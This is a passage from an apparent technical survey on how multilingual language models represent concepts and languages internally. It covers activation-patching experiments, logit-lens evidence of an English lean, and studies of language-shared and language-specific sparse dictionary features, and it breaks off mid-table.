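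At most checkpoints and for most language pairs, patching in the average produced the right word at least as often as asking the model for that translation directly. Körner and colleagues conclude that the shared space appears early and that training then refines it. They had expected that the model might start with separate representations for each language and merge them later, but found little sign of this. The earliest results are weak evidence, though, because much of the output at the first two checkpoints was gibberish, so patching could match direct translation without producing many correct words.

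How well the patch works depends on the output language. The gains were largest for English, which made up half of the training text in the first phase, smaller for Chinese (3 to 4 per cent of the text) and smallest for Russian (2 to 3 per cent). The input language of the target prompt mattered much less, presumably because the patch replaces the model's representation of the input word. In the last tenth of training, the developers added text translated between many languages rather than mainly to and from English, and direct translation improved for less common languages such as Estonian and Finnish. They also increased the share of high-quality text then, so the added translations may not be the only cause of the improvement.

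Körner and colleagues also used vectors from a task in which the model only copies an English word. If the shared space were English, these vectors should work best. They did at first for English output, but for Chinese and Russian output they did no better than the average over other languages, and sometimes worse. This is weak evidence against the strong English-centred picture, because the English vector comes from one language pair and the average from dozens, so the average may simply be the better estimate. The advantage of English steering vectors has the same problem in the other direction. In OLMo-2, a model trained on an English corpus, the English vectors were generally better than the average, especially early in training. The gap was much smaller in EuroLLM and Apertus, which were trained on far more text in other languages.

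Some of the gains from patching come from changes in word choice rather than better translation. Native speakers who checked the outputs by hand found that patching often changed which sense of a word the model picked. French "avocat" can mean "attorney" or "avocado". The unpatched model wrote "avocado", and the patched one wrote "attorney", the expected answer. Other languages don't use one word for both, so the average contains only the meaning the languages share. Patching also stopped the model from copying words that look English. For example, French "tour" became "tower" instead of staying "tour". In these cases the average helped by removing something specific to French. We'd expect this if there is a remainder r_L, so the higher scores are partly evidence of language-specific information in the ordinary vectors.

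The shared part is also worse for rare words. With English as the output language, patching translated the most frequent nouns correctly from early on, but almost never translated some of the least frequent ones correctly. For French and Spanish input, the patched model made more mistakes on the rarest words than the unpatched model, so the average lost information that the model had about them. Many wrong answers were close in meaning, such as "drink" for "liquor", and answers were more often too general than too specific. A dictionary feature that tracked only the shared part might be too coarse in the same way.

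### Looking up a fact

In the BOOK and LEMON experiment, the output language comes before the concept. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, found what looks like the opposite order when models complete sentences such as "The capital of France is". They always copied the last token's vector from an English prompt, and used three combinations:

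- They patched "The capital of France is" into "The language spoken in Germany is". In the middle layers the answer became "Berlin", so the vector contained the relation (capital of) but no country or city yet. In later layers it became "Paris".
- They patched "France's capital is" into the Spanish for "The capital of Germany is". Just before the model retrieved the answer, the output was often "Berlin" in its English spelling, so the vector by then specified English but still not the city.
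- They patched "France's capital is" into the Spanish for "The official language of France is". At somewhat earlier layers, the output was often "París", in Spanish. The vector had supplied the relation and left the language alone.

In XGLM and the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM, the relation comes first, the output language second and the answer last. Fierro and colleagues interpret the last token's vector as a function that the model applies to the subject of the sentence, such as "find the capital and say it in English". In a translation prompt the function is "translate into Italian", so the output language is part of the instruction from the start. On this reading, the results for factual recall and translation don't conflict much, because the content that comes early in factual recall is the question, and the answer comes late in both tasks.

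The order also depends on the architecture. In mT5, which processes the prompt with an encoder and generates the answer with a decoder, the relation and the language arrive at about the same layers. Fierro and colleagues think this is because every decoder layer has access to the encoder's final output, so the decoder doesn't need to collect the information in stages.

A vector for "capital of" taken from an English prompt works on a Spanish sentence about Germany, which is hard to explain if each language has its own store of facts. But every donor prompt was in English, so we can't tell whether a vector from a Turkish prompt would have worked as well in Spanish.

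Two other studies of factual recall agree that many errors can arise in the last layers, but they describe the middle layers differently. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) reports that models represent facts in a language-independent space through most of their layers, and often answer wrongly because the late switch to the target language fails. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, propose that the model recalls the fact through an English-centric mechanism and then converts the answer into the target language. Together, their interventions raised accuracy by more than 35 per cent for the language with the worst recall. A shared space biased towards English would fit both descriptions.

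### Is it the content or the instruction?

To separate the effects of content and instruction, Qian and Scherrer looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another, for example well from Hindi into English and badly from Kashmiri into Chinese. Every prompt ends with the name of the output language and a colon. They copied the vector for that last token from the good run into the bad one, at one layer and only for the first word of the answer, and let the model write the rest undisturbed. They used four donors:

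- **matched**: the vector from the good run on the same sentence;
- **shuffled**: the vector from a good run on a different sentence;
- **mean**: the average over all the good runs, scaled back up to the usual length;
- **mean difference**: the average over the good runs minus the average over the bad ones, which they added to the existing vector instead of replacing it.

Only the matched donor contains the content of the particular sentence.

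Their main model was the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B. In six of the 22 pairs of directions, the good run translates into English and the bad one into another language. For these six pairs, they compared the patched output with the correct English translation using chrF++, a score out of 100 for overlap in short strings of characters and words. Patches before layer 15 had almost no effect. The four donors raised the score by 6 to 8 points at layer 15 and by 28 to 32 at layer 16. The matched donor had no advantage over the shuffled one at either layer. A vector from an unrelated sentence and a single direction used for every sentence both turned the output into English just as well.

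The content began to matter at layer 17, where the matched donor raised the score by 36.1 points and the shuffled one by 31.8. The effect is clearer in the seven pairs where both runs write the same language, because a patch can't change the language. In those pairs, the matched donor improved the translation by 1.8 points and the shuffled one made it 2.4 points worse. Qian and Scherrer also tried multiple-choice questions about a text, choosing ones that the model answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. With the matched donor, accuracy rose from 22 per cent at layer 16 to 71 per cent at layer 17. With the shuffled donor, it stayed at about 26 per cent, roughly what guessing among four options would give.

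Most other output languages became available only at about layer 24, and the patches were much less effective. Patching from a run that translated into Chinese changed the language of at most 44 per cent of outputs that should have been in Khmer. Between closely related languages, the figures were 12 per cent for Nynorsk to Swedish and 8 per cent for Ukrainian to Russian.

The order was the same in two other models, though the layers differ:

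| Model | Switch to English | Content | Specific other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B (34 layers) | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (32 layers) | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The first two stages are less distinct in Llama, because the switch to English builds up over layers 10 to 13 and the matched donor already has a slight advantage at layer 13.

Qian and Scherrer call the first stage a default English signal. The patches alone don't establish a default, because the donor prompts were requests for English. The switch at layer 16 shows only that such a request has taken effect by then. Their lens reading is better evidence, because English function words also appear at these layers when the model is supposed to write Nynorsk.

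The default may also be broader than English. Qian and Scherrer found that languages in Latin script with a lot of training text switch early along with English, and in one place they describe the default as "English and high-resource Latin". But they tested only one clear case, a pair whose good run translates into German. Swedish switched late, but they tested it only against Nynorsk, which is so similar that a switch may be harder to produce or detect. A few more pairs with French, Spanish or Italian output would show whether the default is English, a group of European languages, or whatever is common in the training text.

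This might explain part of the disagreement with Dumas and colleagues, who found that the output language comes before the concept. Their output language was Italian, which is also fairly common and written in Latin script. It can't be the whole explanation, because *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) found the same order when patching translations of short phrases in mGPT, Aya Expanse and Llama 3, and its test languages include Chinese, Russian, Turkish and Japanese. But that paper dates each stage by the layer where patching has its largest effect, while Qian and Scherrer date content by the first layer where it has any effect. Content that starts to matter at layer 17 and has its largest effect at layer 28 would be dated to layer 17 by Qian and Scherrer's measure and to layer 28 by the other.

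### Can dictionary features reproduce the switch?

The mean-difference patch adds one direction to the vector, so a sparse dictionary might have a feature for it, such as "write in English". Qian and Scherrer tested this with the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries. For each pair, they ranked the features that distinguish the good runs from the bad ones, checked by hand that these related to the right languages, and kept three to seven per layer. They then removed the features for the bad run's language, added those for the good run's language, or did both.

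| Dictionaries | Reconstruction score | English outputs, whole-vector patches | English outputs, feature edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | 0.90–0.96 | 76–97% | 0–5% |
| Qwen-Scope | 0.45–0.73 | 50–79% | about 0% |
| Llama-Scope | 0.26–0.55 | not part of this test | not run |

In Gemma, the rate is also 0–5 per cent with no intervention, so the feature edits had no effect. Using up to 100 features, making the edits four times as strong, or switching to a smaller dictionary made no difference. Qian and Scherrer didn't run the feature test on Llama because its dictionaries rebuild the vectors too poorly. Poor rebuilding also makes the Qwen result hard to interpret.

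They also measured how much of the switch direction the features can express. Let r be the average good vector minus the average bad one, and let r̂ be the closest one can get to r by adding and subtracting the decoder directions of the top 50 features. The share of r that they account for is

R² = 1 − ‖r − r̂‖² ÷ ‖r‖²

In Gemma, the fit was 0.80 at layer 13, fell to 0.48 at layer 15 and 0.54 at layer 16, the layers where the switch to English happens, and recovered to 0.76 at layer 17. Doubling the number of features raised the fit at layer 15 only from 0.48 to 0.54.

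So a dictionary can reconstruct a vector with an error less than a tenth as long as the vector itself, and still have no small set of features for a direction that determines the output language. It then has reconstruction coverage without feature coverage. The missing part of the signal could be spread over many features, or it could lie in the reconstruction error. Patching in the dictionary's full reconstruction would help distinguish the two, because the language switch should survive in the first case and weaken in the second.

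The result is reversed for closely related languages. At layers 24 and 25, the top 50 features account for 91 to 95 per cent of the direction that separates Nynorsk from Swedish or Ukrainian from Russian, but adding those features didn't change the language. This is a weak test of the features, because even patching the whole vector changed only 6 or 7 per cent of outputs, compared with 0 to 3 per cent without a patch. The choice between such languages may depend on other positions in the prompt. For an auditor, this means a feature can accurately indicate the language at a position where editing the feature has no effect.

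The dictionary did better on content. Qian and Scherrer divided the active features of each good run into shared ones, which fire on at least 90 per cent of the sentences for that pair, and sentence-specific ones. They then subtracted the sentence-specific features from the donor vector. Compared with the full matched vector, this improved the English output by 4.6 points at layer 16, but worsened it by 3.6 points at layer 17 and by 18.5 points at layer 28. Removing the same amount of randomly chosen active features did more damage. The sentence-specific features therefore start to matter at the same layer where the matched donor starts to beat the shuffled one. This is good evidence that these features jointly carry some of the sentence's content, though it doesn't show whether any one of them tracks a single meaning.

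All these scores are for one token, the colon at the end of a translation prompt, and may not hold for ordinary text. The three suites also differ in design and in the model they were made for, so the gap between Gemma and Llama is not evidence of how the language of the dictionaries' training text affects the scores.

### A shared space with an English lean

The lens results and the patching results can both be correct. In the invented FLOWER example, the lens showed English because the concept part of the vector lay closer to the English output row. A patch could still move that concept from a German prompt into a Chinese answer, as long as the later layers use the same concept part for every language.

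*Separating Syntax from Language* gives an example in which the middle layers of Llama 3 read out as English words, but in the word order of the output language. When the model translates "red apple" from German into French, the noun has to come first ("pomme rouge"), and the middle layers read out as "apple" at that point. From French into German, the adjective comes first ("roter Apfel"), and they read out as "red". If the model first wrote the phrase in English and then translated it, "red" would come first both times. The patching results are consistent with this. When the donor prompt asks for "red chair" in Dutch and the target prompt asks for "green car" in French, Llama 3's answer changes from "voiture" (car) to "verte" (green) at layer 14, to the Dutch "groene" at layer 17, and to "rode" (red) at layer 19. However, the effect of word order alone is small, at most 0.1 in probability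 on average and close to zero in mGPT.

The lean toward English varies with the training text, but the shared space doesn't seem to depend on that lean. mGPT, whose training text has no dominant language, shows no English in its middle layers, yet patching still changes the output language and the content at separate layers. When Bayazit and colleagues applied the lens to translations between languages other than English, English words were strong competitors in Llama 2, weaker in Aya 23 and weaker still in Apertus. Instruction tuning, which often uses mostly English examples, hardly changed this.

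Which part of the vector leans toward English is less clear. In the FLOWER example, it was the concept part. But the switch at layer 16 in Gemma came from a direction that was the same for every sentence, so at least some of the lean may belong to the language part, with English or a group of common European languages as its starting value. If all of it does, the concept part could be neutral. Removing that direction from the middle layers and applying the lens again would test this. If English words still ranked highest, the lean would have to be somewhere else, possibly in the concept part.

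## Are dictionary features shared between languages or tied to one?

If a vector is the sum of a shared concept part and a language part, a dictionary trained on enough languages should learn some features that fire on a meaning in any language and others that mark the language. Several research groups have found both. But training a dictionary only on English vectors doesn't reward features that are useful only for Turkish, so most features that fire on a Turkish sentence will also fire on English. This can make a model look more language-neutral than it is.

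### Grammatical number, gender and tense

Many languages mark the same grammatical distinctions with different words and endings, so grammar is a good test of whether languages share features. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained one dictionary for Llama-3-8B, a mostly English model, and another for Aya-23-8B, which was designed for 23 languages. They trained both on middle-layer vectors from 250 million tokens of the Pile, a mostly English corpus.

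They then trained a simple classifier for each combination of language and concept, such as plural number in Turkish. Each classifier predicts whether the concept is present in a sentence from the model's middle-layer vectors. For each classifier, they estimated how much every feature affects the prediction and kept the 32 most influential. They compared these lists across languages by dividing the number of shared features by the number of distinct features. The overlap reached 50 per cent for some concepts, which for two lists of 32 means about 21 shared features (21 ÷ 43 ≈ 0.49). Llama and Aya had similar overlaps, so Aya's more balanced training text seems to have made little difference.

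One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that inflect for gender. English marks gender on little more than pronouns such as "he" and "she", yet the dictionary learned this feature, which matters for gender in French and Hebrew, from the Pile, a mostly English corpus. The small amount of other text in the Pile may have helped.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested whether the classifiers rely on the shared features by removing every feature that was on the list for at least two languages. Average performance for Llama 3 fell to 61 per cent, which they describe as near chance. Two languages is a lenient threshold for calling a feature multilingual, but removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered performance almost as much, to 64 per cent. The classifiers therefore seem to rely mostly on a small set of very multilingual features.

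The classifiers aren't part of the model, so this experiment doesn't show that the model uses the features when it writes. In another experiment, Brinkmann and colleagues changed the value of a single feature while the models translated sentences. This often changed the one property they targeted (tense, number or gender) and seldom affected the other two. For some concepts, changing one feature was often not enough, and the new values usually had to be outside the normal range. Some features with a large effect on the classifiers seemed to have less effect on the output.

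The dictionary also fits some languages better than others. Brinkmann and colleagues replaced Llama 3's vectors with the dictionary's reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted text, on a scale where 0 matches the result of setting the vectors to zero and 1 matches the result with the original vectors. The score was 0.93 for English and French, 0.85 for Turkish and 0.81 for Chinese. If the dictionary fails to reconstruct information specific to Chinese, the feature lists overstate how much Chinese shares with other languages.

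### A circuit for opposites

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how features work together in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse dictionary that imitates the model's feed-forward networks. Each layer of a transformer contains one of these networks, which processes one token at a time. A transcoder predicts the network's output from its input, rather than rebuilding a vector from itself. In the cross-layer version, a feature that reads from one layer can also contribute to the outputs of all later layers. Researchers can then graph which features influence which others, and keep only those that matter most for the answer.

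Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The graphs for the three prompts have much the same structure. Features for smallness and for the antonym relation lead to features for largeness, and separate features that detect the language of the prompt help select the English, French or Chinese word. Of the 27 features in the multilingual parts of the graphs, 20 fire on all three prompts, but only 10 appear in all three graphs after pruning. A feature can therefore fire in all three languages and still matter for the answer in only some of them.

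They then edited each part separately. When they replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. When they replaced the smallness features with heat features, also from an English prompt, it gave the opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer. The synonym edit began to work at about four times the features' normal strength in all three languages, but its full effect needed six times.

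Qian and Scherrer couldn't change Gemma's output language by editing features. Lindsey and colleagues may have succeeded because they replaced a whole group of language features in the first few layers. Their transcoder is also very large, with 30 million features across all layers.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" also tested whether sharing extends beyond three short prompts. It recorded every feature that fired anywhere in a paragraph and in its French and Chinese translations, measured the overlap as Brinkmann and colleagues did, and compared it with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs. Features in the first and last layers were highly specific to a language, while those in the middle layers were shared more. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more features shared between languages than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese.

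English still has an advantage when the model chooses a word. The shared features for largeness connect more strongly and directly to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages. Output in those languages depends more on extra features for saying a particular word in a particular language. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as "a multilingual representation in which English is the default output", which fits the invented FLOWER example.

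They don't specify the languages in the transcoder's training text when they discuss these circuits, so it is hard to tell whether the dictionary could have missed features specific to French or Chinese. They say their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are among the successes.

### Does sharing depend on English?

To test this directly, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20 to 90 per cent of the text, depending on the model, and the other languages split the rest evenly. One further model was trained without English. They fitted the transcoders to vectors sampled equally from each language, so the results shouldn't reflect a dictionary's bias towards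 English.

They gave each feature a multilingual score. If p₁ to p₅ are the shares of a feature's active text samples that come from each of the five languages, then

score = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₅ log p₅) ÷ log 5

A feature that fires in only one language scores 0, one that fires equally in two scores 0.43, and one that fires equally in all five scores 1.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. The pattern was the same whether English was dominant, one language among five, or absent. An existing one-billion-parameter Llama model also showed the pattern, but the four-layer models didn't, which suggests the pattern requires a certain depth. Harrasse and colleagues conclude that a shared space results from the architecture, not from one language's dominance.

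A high score doesn't prove that a feature has the same meaning in every language, because a feature that fires on digits would also score close to 1. Harrasse and colleagues' graphs of particular sentences are more informative. They contain multilingual clusters in the middle layers for content words, while the circuits for determiners such as "the" remain mostly language-specific. Some connections between meanings also seem to belong to one language. In one model, Arabic features linked "qalb" ("heart") to an older sense of change or transformation.

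English still had some influence. Its features overlapped with those of other languages by 77 to 84 per cent, with more overlap when the model had seen more English. The other languages overlapped with one another by 89 per cent. In the late layers, a few features fired on at least half the tokens in their language, and the dominant language had fewer of these features than the others. As in Claude, English may need fewer of them because it is the default.

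### Features tied to one language

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features that belong to a single language. They used ready-made dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, none of them trained on curated multilingual text. The Gemma dictionaries were trained mainly on English. For translations of the same sentences into ten languages, they ranked the features for each language L by

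ν = average activation in L − average activation in the other nine languages

For most languages, one or two features in each layer had a much higher ν than the rest. Removing a language's top two features made the model much worse at predicting text in that language, but usually had little effect on other languages. But in six layers of the smaller Gemma, one of the top two French features was also one of the top two for Spanish.

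Language-specific features respond to context as well as to individual words. When Deng and colleagues put the beginning of a Spanish sentence before a French or Korean noun, the Spanish features fired more strongly on the noun, and the features for the noun's own language fired more weakly. The effect was larger for French, perhaps because it is closer to Spanish.

So even a mostly English dictionary can have features for Chinese or Korean. But ν is higher for features that fire strongly and often. Suppose two features fire only on Korean text. One has an activation of 50 on every Korean token, and the other has an activation of 50 on one Korean token in a thousand, where the text mentions a Korean custom. The first has a ν of 50 and the second only 0.05. The method is therefore good at finding features that indicate which language a text is in, but it could easily miss a feature for a concept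 that occurs only in Korean.

A search by Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, has a similar bias. Their main dictionaries are for a small Llama 3.2 model and were trained on the multilingual corpus RedPajama v2. They counted a feature as language-specific if it met three conditions:

- It fires on more than 10 per cent of the tokens in a language.
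- It fires in at least 98 per cent of the text samples in that language.
- It fires less than half as often in each of the 14 other languages they tested.

Only 540 of about two million features qualified, mostly in the middle and late layers. The remaining features aren't necessarily shared, since a feature that fires on 9 per cent of Thai tokens and on no tokens in other languages would fail the first condition. The search probably also misses many English features. Andrylie and colleagues suspect that English features are narrower and fire less often, because English dominates the training of both the model and the dictionaries.

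Some of the 540 features have descriptions that sound like concepts. For example, two Korean features are described as being about King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet. But to qualify as Korean, a feature must fire on more than a tenth of all Korean tokens in the sample, most of which have nothing to do with King Sejong. The descriptions fit the passages where the features fire most strongly but leave out much of the rest. Andrylie and colleagues found that this was a general problem. When they used the descriptions to predict where features fire, 85 per cent of the predicted cases were correct, but the predictions found only 64 per cent of the actual ones. Some strong activations are also in the wrong language, such as those of a feature that qualified as Japanese but fires strongly on parts of Bulgarian words.

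Andrylie and colleagues found that the features shared by nine or more languages were mostly in the early and middle layers, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found that the first layers of Claude were highly language-specific. The results may differ because Andrylie and colleagues looked only at very frequent features, but they also used a different model and a different kind of dictionary.

### Tiny Aya and the Irish problem

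Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* describes dictionaries for a model that was designed for more than 70 languages. The training text was a balanced selection from the CulturaX corpus in 61 languages, so these dictionaries had a much better chance of learning language-specific features than those based on the Pile. Each has 16,384 features, which the researchers classified by where they fired on about 1,000 sentences translated into all 61 languages. In the main version of the model, the results were:

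| Type of feature | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Universal: fires broadly across scripts | 12,504 | 76% |
| Script-specific: at least half of its firing is in one script | 975 | 6% |
| Language-specific: at least 60% of its firing is in one language | 226 | 1.4% |
| Mixed | 2,640 | 16% |

The first count was very different, with 941 language-specific features, 752 of them Irish. Irish had so many because about 645 features fire on an average Irish token, compared with 143 on an English one and 90 on a Gujarati one. For example, a feature that fires only in Irish and English, and accounts for one in a thousand of all firings in each, fires on 64.5 per cent of Irish tokens and 14.3 per cent of English ones. On equal amounts of text, 82 per cent of its firings are in Irish, so the 60 per cent rule makes it an Irish feature. The researchers corrected for this by giving every language the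 same total amount of firing. Half of the example feature's firings would then be in each language, so it would no longer count as language-specific.

Even after the correction, Irish accounts for 93 of the 226 features, and 40 of the 61 languages have at most one feature each. Cohere Labs doesn't know why Irish activates so many. Splitting words into more tokens doesn't explain the differences between languages in general, though it may contribute for Irish. The dictionary may also have few good features for Irish and so rebuild it from many weak ones, in which case the high count would be a sign of poor coverage.

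These results all come from layer 28 of 36. Lindsey and Harrasse both found that sharing varies greatly with depth, so the 76 per cent figure can't be applied to the whole model. The dictionary's training text also left out six African languages: Hausa, Igbo, Shona, Wolof, Xhosa and Zulu. This matters most for the version of Tiny Aya that specialises in Africa and West Asia. It had no more language-specific features than the other versions, but the dictionary couldn't learn any for these six languages.

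The four regional versions had almost the same number of features of each type, but that doesn't show that the features themselves are the same. The researchers trained a separate dictionary for each version, so feature 100 in one is unrelated to feature 100 in another. The similar totals might still mean that regional training reuses existing features instead of creating new ones.

### Why the counts vary so much

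The share of features found to be language-specific ranges from a few hundred in two million to more than one in a hundred, partly because the studies use different rules. For example, a feature might fire on 12 per cent of Korean tokens, 5 per cent of Japanese tokens and 1 per cent of tokens in each of 13 other languages. If it also fired in nearly every Korean text, Andrylie and colleagues would call it Korean, because its rate in Japanese is less than half its rate in Korean. If their cut-off were 40 per cent instead of half, it would count as shared by Korean and Japanese. It wouldn't be language-specific under the Tiny Aya rule, because Korean accounts for only 40 per cent of its firing (12 of the 30 percentage points across all 15 languages).

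The counts also depend on the threshold for treating a feature as active. The researchers trained the Tiny Aya dictionaries to use an average of 64 features per token, but the thresholds in the released versions let through about 140. Many of the additional activations are presumably weak, and a feature that fires weakly in many languages can be classed as universal. Cohere Labs therefore puts more trust in the finding that most features are shared than in the exact figure of 76 per cent. Dictionaries that keep a fixed number of features can instead make a shared feature look specific to one language. If a dictionary keeps 128 features, one that ranks 128th in English and 129th in German looks like an English feature.

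Features that fire often also overlap by chance. If each of two texts activates a random fraction p of the features, the expected overlap is about

p² ÷ (2p − p²) = p ÷ (2 − p)

Two passages can activate some of the same features by chance. If each feature is active in each passage independently with probability p, the expected overlap (features active in both passages divided by features active in either) is about p/(2 − p), which is 3 per cent when p is 0.05 and 33 per cent when p is 0.5. Longer passages activate more features, so they overlap more even when their meanings have nothing in common. This is why the comparison with unrelated paragraphs in the Claude study is important.

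Dictionaries trained on the same text learn partly different features, so a second dictionary could give a different count even under the same rules. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) examines this, and the fraction of matching features there also depends on a threshold.

### Can shared features stand in for one another?

A feature that fires in two languages could fire at different strengths, or the model's later layers could use it differently in each. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) tested whether such shared features are interchangeable. They had five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters solve school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and kept only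 the problems a model solved in all six. They then trained dictionaries on the models' activity during these solutions.

For each pair of languages, the researchers compared positions at the same distance from the end of the reasoning and found the features active in both. They copied the strengths of these features from one language into the other, left everything else unchanged, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They tested ordinary dictionaries and a new type, GI-SAE, whose training also rewards similar feature activations for the same problem in different languages.

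| Model | Active features shared, ordinary dictionary | Layers where GI-SAE reduced the disruption per shared feature |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 0 of 16 |

GI-SAE made the features of different languages more similar at nearly every layer, but it reduced the disruption at only half of them. Similarity increased most in Llama, yet GI-SAE failed to reduce the disruption at most of Llama's layers. Similar activations are therefore not good evidence that one language's features can replace another's.

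Gemma shares by far the most features between languages, but about 90 per cent of its active features are the same even when the two problems are different. At the one layer where Bogdanov and Huang tested this, copying feature strengths from an unrelated problem was no more disruptive than copying them from the same problem in another language. Many of Gemma's shared features may be active on almost any maths text. But at layer 15, where 96 per cent of the active features were shared, swapping their strengths between languages changed the model's most likely next token in 63 per cent of cases.

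The low figure for Llama is hard to compare with the large overlaps found by Brinkmann and colleagues, who used a bigger Llama model and looked only at the features most relevant to one grammatical concept. Bogdanov and Huang had only 60 usable problems for their Llama model, and its solutions aren't translations of one another, so fifty tokens before the end, the German solution may be at a different step from the French one.

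The measure of disruption also depends on the number of shared features, because Bogdanov and Huang divide the total change by that number. At layer 17 of the smaller Qwen, GI-SAE raised the number of shared features from about 19 to 47 and lowered the disruption per feature from 0.046 to 0.029. This counts as an improvement even though the total disruption rose from about 0.88 to 1.36. Layers like this are exceptions in Qwen, and in 21 of its 25 layers GI-SAE also reduced how often the swap changed the most likely next token.

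Some of the disruption may come from differences in wording rather than language. Bogdanov and Huang had only one solution per problem in each language, so they couldn't measure the effect of swapping features between two differently worded German solutions. When they examined the most consistently shared features by hand, they found mainly markers of the text's structure, such as the punctuation at the end of a sentence or the verb that introduces the answer. The features involved in the calculations may be shared to a different extent.

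## What must hold for an English-trained dictionary to capture a concept from another language?

Even if most features are common to many languages, an English-trained dictionary may lack a feature for a particular foreign concept. One example is jeonse, a Korean way of renting a home in which the tenant pays a very large deposit instead of monthly rent and gets it back when the lease ends. The model's training data includes Korean text, which mentions jeonse often, but the dictionary's English training text mentions it only where someone writes about Korean housing.

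The equations of a sparse dictionary imply what it needs in order to capture such a concept. The argument below is a derivation from those equations and a simplified model of the vector, not an experimental finding, although experiments support some of its steps. Suppose that the vector at a token is a sum:

h = z_C + z_L + x

Here z_C is the part for the concept, z_L the part for the language, and x the part for everything else in the context. Dumas and colleagues write the sum with only the first two terms. Real vectors probably don't split this cleanly, but the sum makes the possible failures easier to see.

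The raw score of a feature with encoder row e and offset b then has one term for each part of the vector:

score = e·z_C + e·z_L + e·x + b

The feature fires if the score is above its threshold. For the dictionary to capture concept C in language L, four conditions must hold:

1. The concept uses a direction that English text also uses.
2. English text uses that direction often enough for the dictionary to learn it.
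3. The language part doesn't push the feature's score below its threshold.
4. The language part doesn't add so much error that it hides the concept.

### A direction that English text uses

Suppose Korean vectors for jeonse have a component along some direction u, and no English vector does. A decoder column that pointed partly along u would add error to every English vector it helped rebuild, so training tends to remove the column's component along u. When the dictionary rebuilds a Korean vector, everything along u therefore stays in the error. The encoder may still respond to u, but that response is arbitrary because training on English did not constrain it.

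An English-trained dictionary can capture a concept that English has no word for, as long as the model also uses that concept's direction for something in English text, such as refundable deposits in general. But the feature's label will then describe the English use, and may be wrong for a Korean concept that shares the direction.

Few concepts from other languages are completely absent from a large English dataset. Billions of English tokens will probably include an article about the housing market in Seoul, for example, so for most concepts the problem is how rarely they appear.

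### How often must the concept occur?

Suppose that a concept occurs once per 10⁵ tokens in language L and once per 10⁹ tokens in English. In 2×10⁹ tokens of English, we'd expect

2×10⁹ × 10⁻⁹ = 2

examples of it. If 5 per cent of the tokens came from L instead, we'd expect

0.05 × 2×10⁹ × 10⁻⁵ = 1,000

examples in L, and about two more in English. Even a trace of L makes a difference. If one token in a thousand came from L, the text would contain about 20 examples in L, ten times as many as in English. This may be how dictionaries trained on mostly English text come to have features for Chinese or Korean.

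Real training runs can be much shorter than 2×10⁹ tokens. *Multilingual Steering by Design* selected 2.1 billion tokens for each dictionary, but its 30,000 training steps of 4,096 tokens cover only about 123 million. Its multilingual text is split evenly between 21 languages, or about 5.9 million tokens each. If L were one of the 21, the concept would occur about 59 times in L. In the English-only text, the expected number is 0.12, so the concept would most likely not occur.

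Having enough examples isn't sufficient, because a dictionary has a limited number of features and concepts compete for them. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, start with a simple case in which each concept is either present or absent. When a concept is present and has no feature, it adds 1 to the loss. When it has a feature, the dictionary rebuilds it perfectly and the loss is only the sparsity penalty λ. If the concept occurs on a fraction p of tokens, giving it a feature therefore lowers the average loss by

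p·(1 − λ)

Since 1 − λ is the same for every concept, a dictionary with N features does best by covering the N most frequent concepts.

Real concepts also differ in how strongly the model represents them. If a feature would remove g from the squared error each time the concept occurs, adding it lowers the average loss by p·(g − λ). When g is smaller than λ, the feature would raise the loss, however common the concept is. An English-trained dictionary could miss a concept for this reason too, if the model represents it strongly in Korean but only faintly in English.

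Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a similar relation between frequency and features in Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then looked for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. To test whether a concept had its own feature, they gave the model a short prompt that mentioned it and took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token. The model labelled these features, and a person judged whether any of the labels singled out the concept. Elements that appeared frequently in the training text almost always had a feature, while rare ones did not.

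A concept had an even chance of its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as live if it fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. Their largest dictionary had about 12 million live features, so the even-chance frequency was a little below one in 12 million tokens. For the invented concept, the rule gives:

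| Dictionary's training text | Frequency of the concept | Live features needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 10⁻⁹ | about 1 billion |
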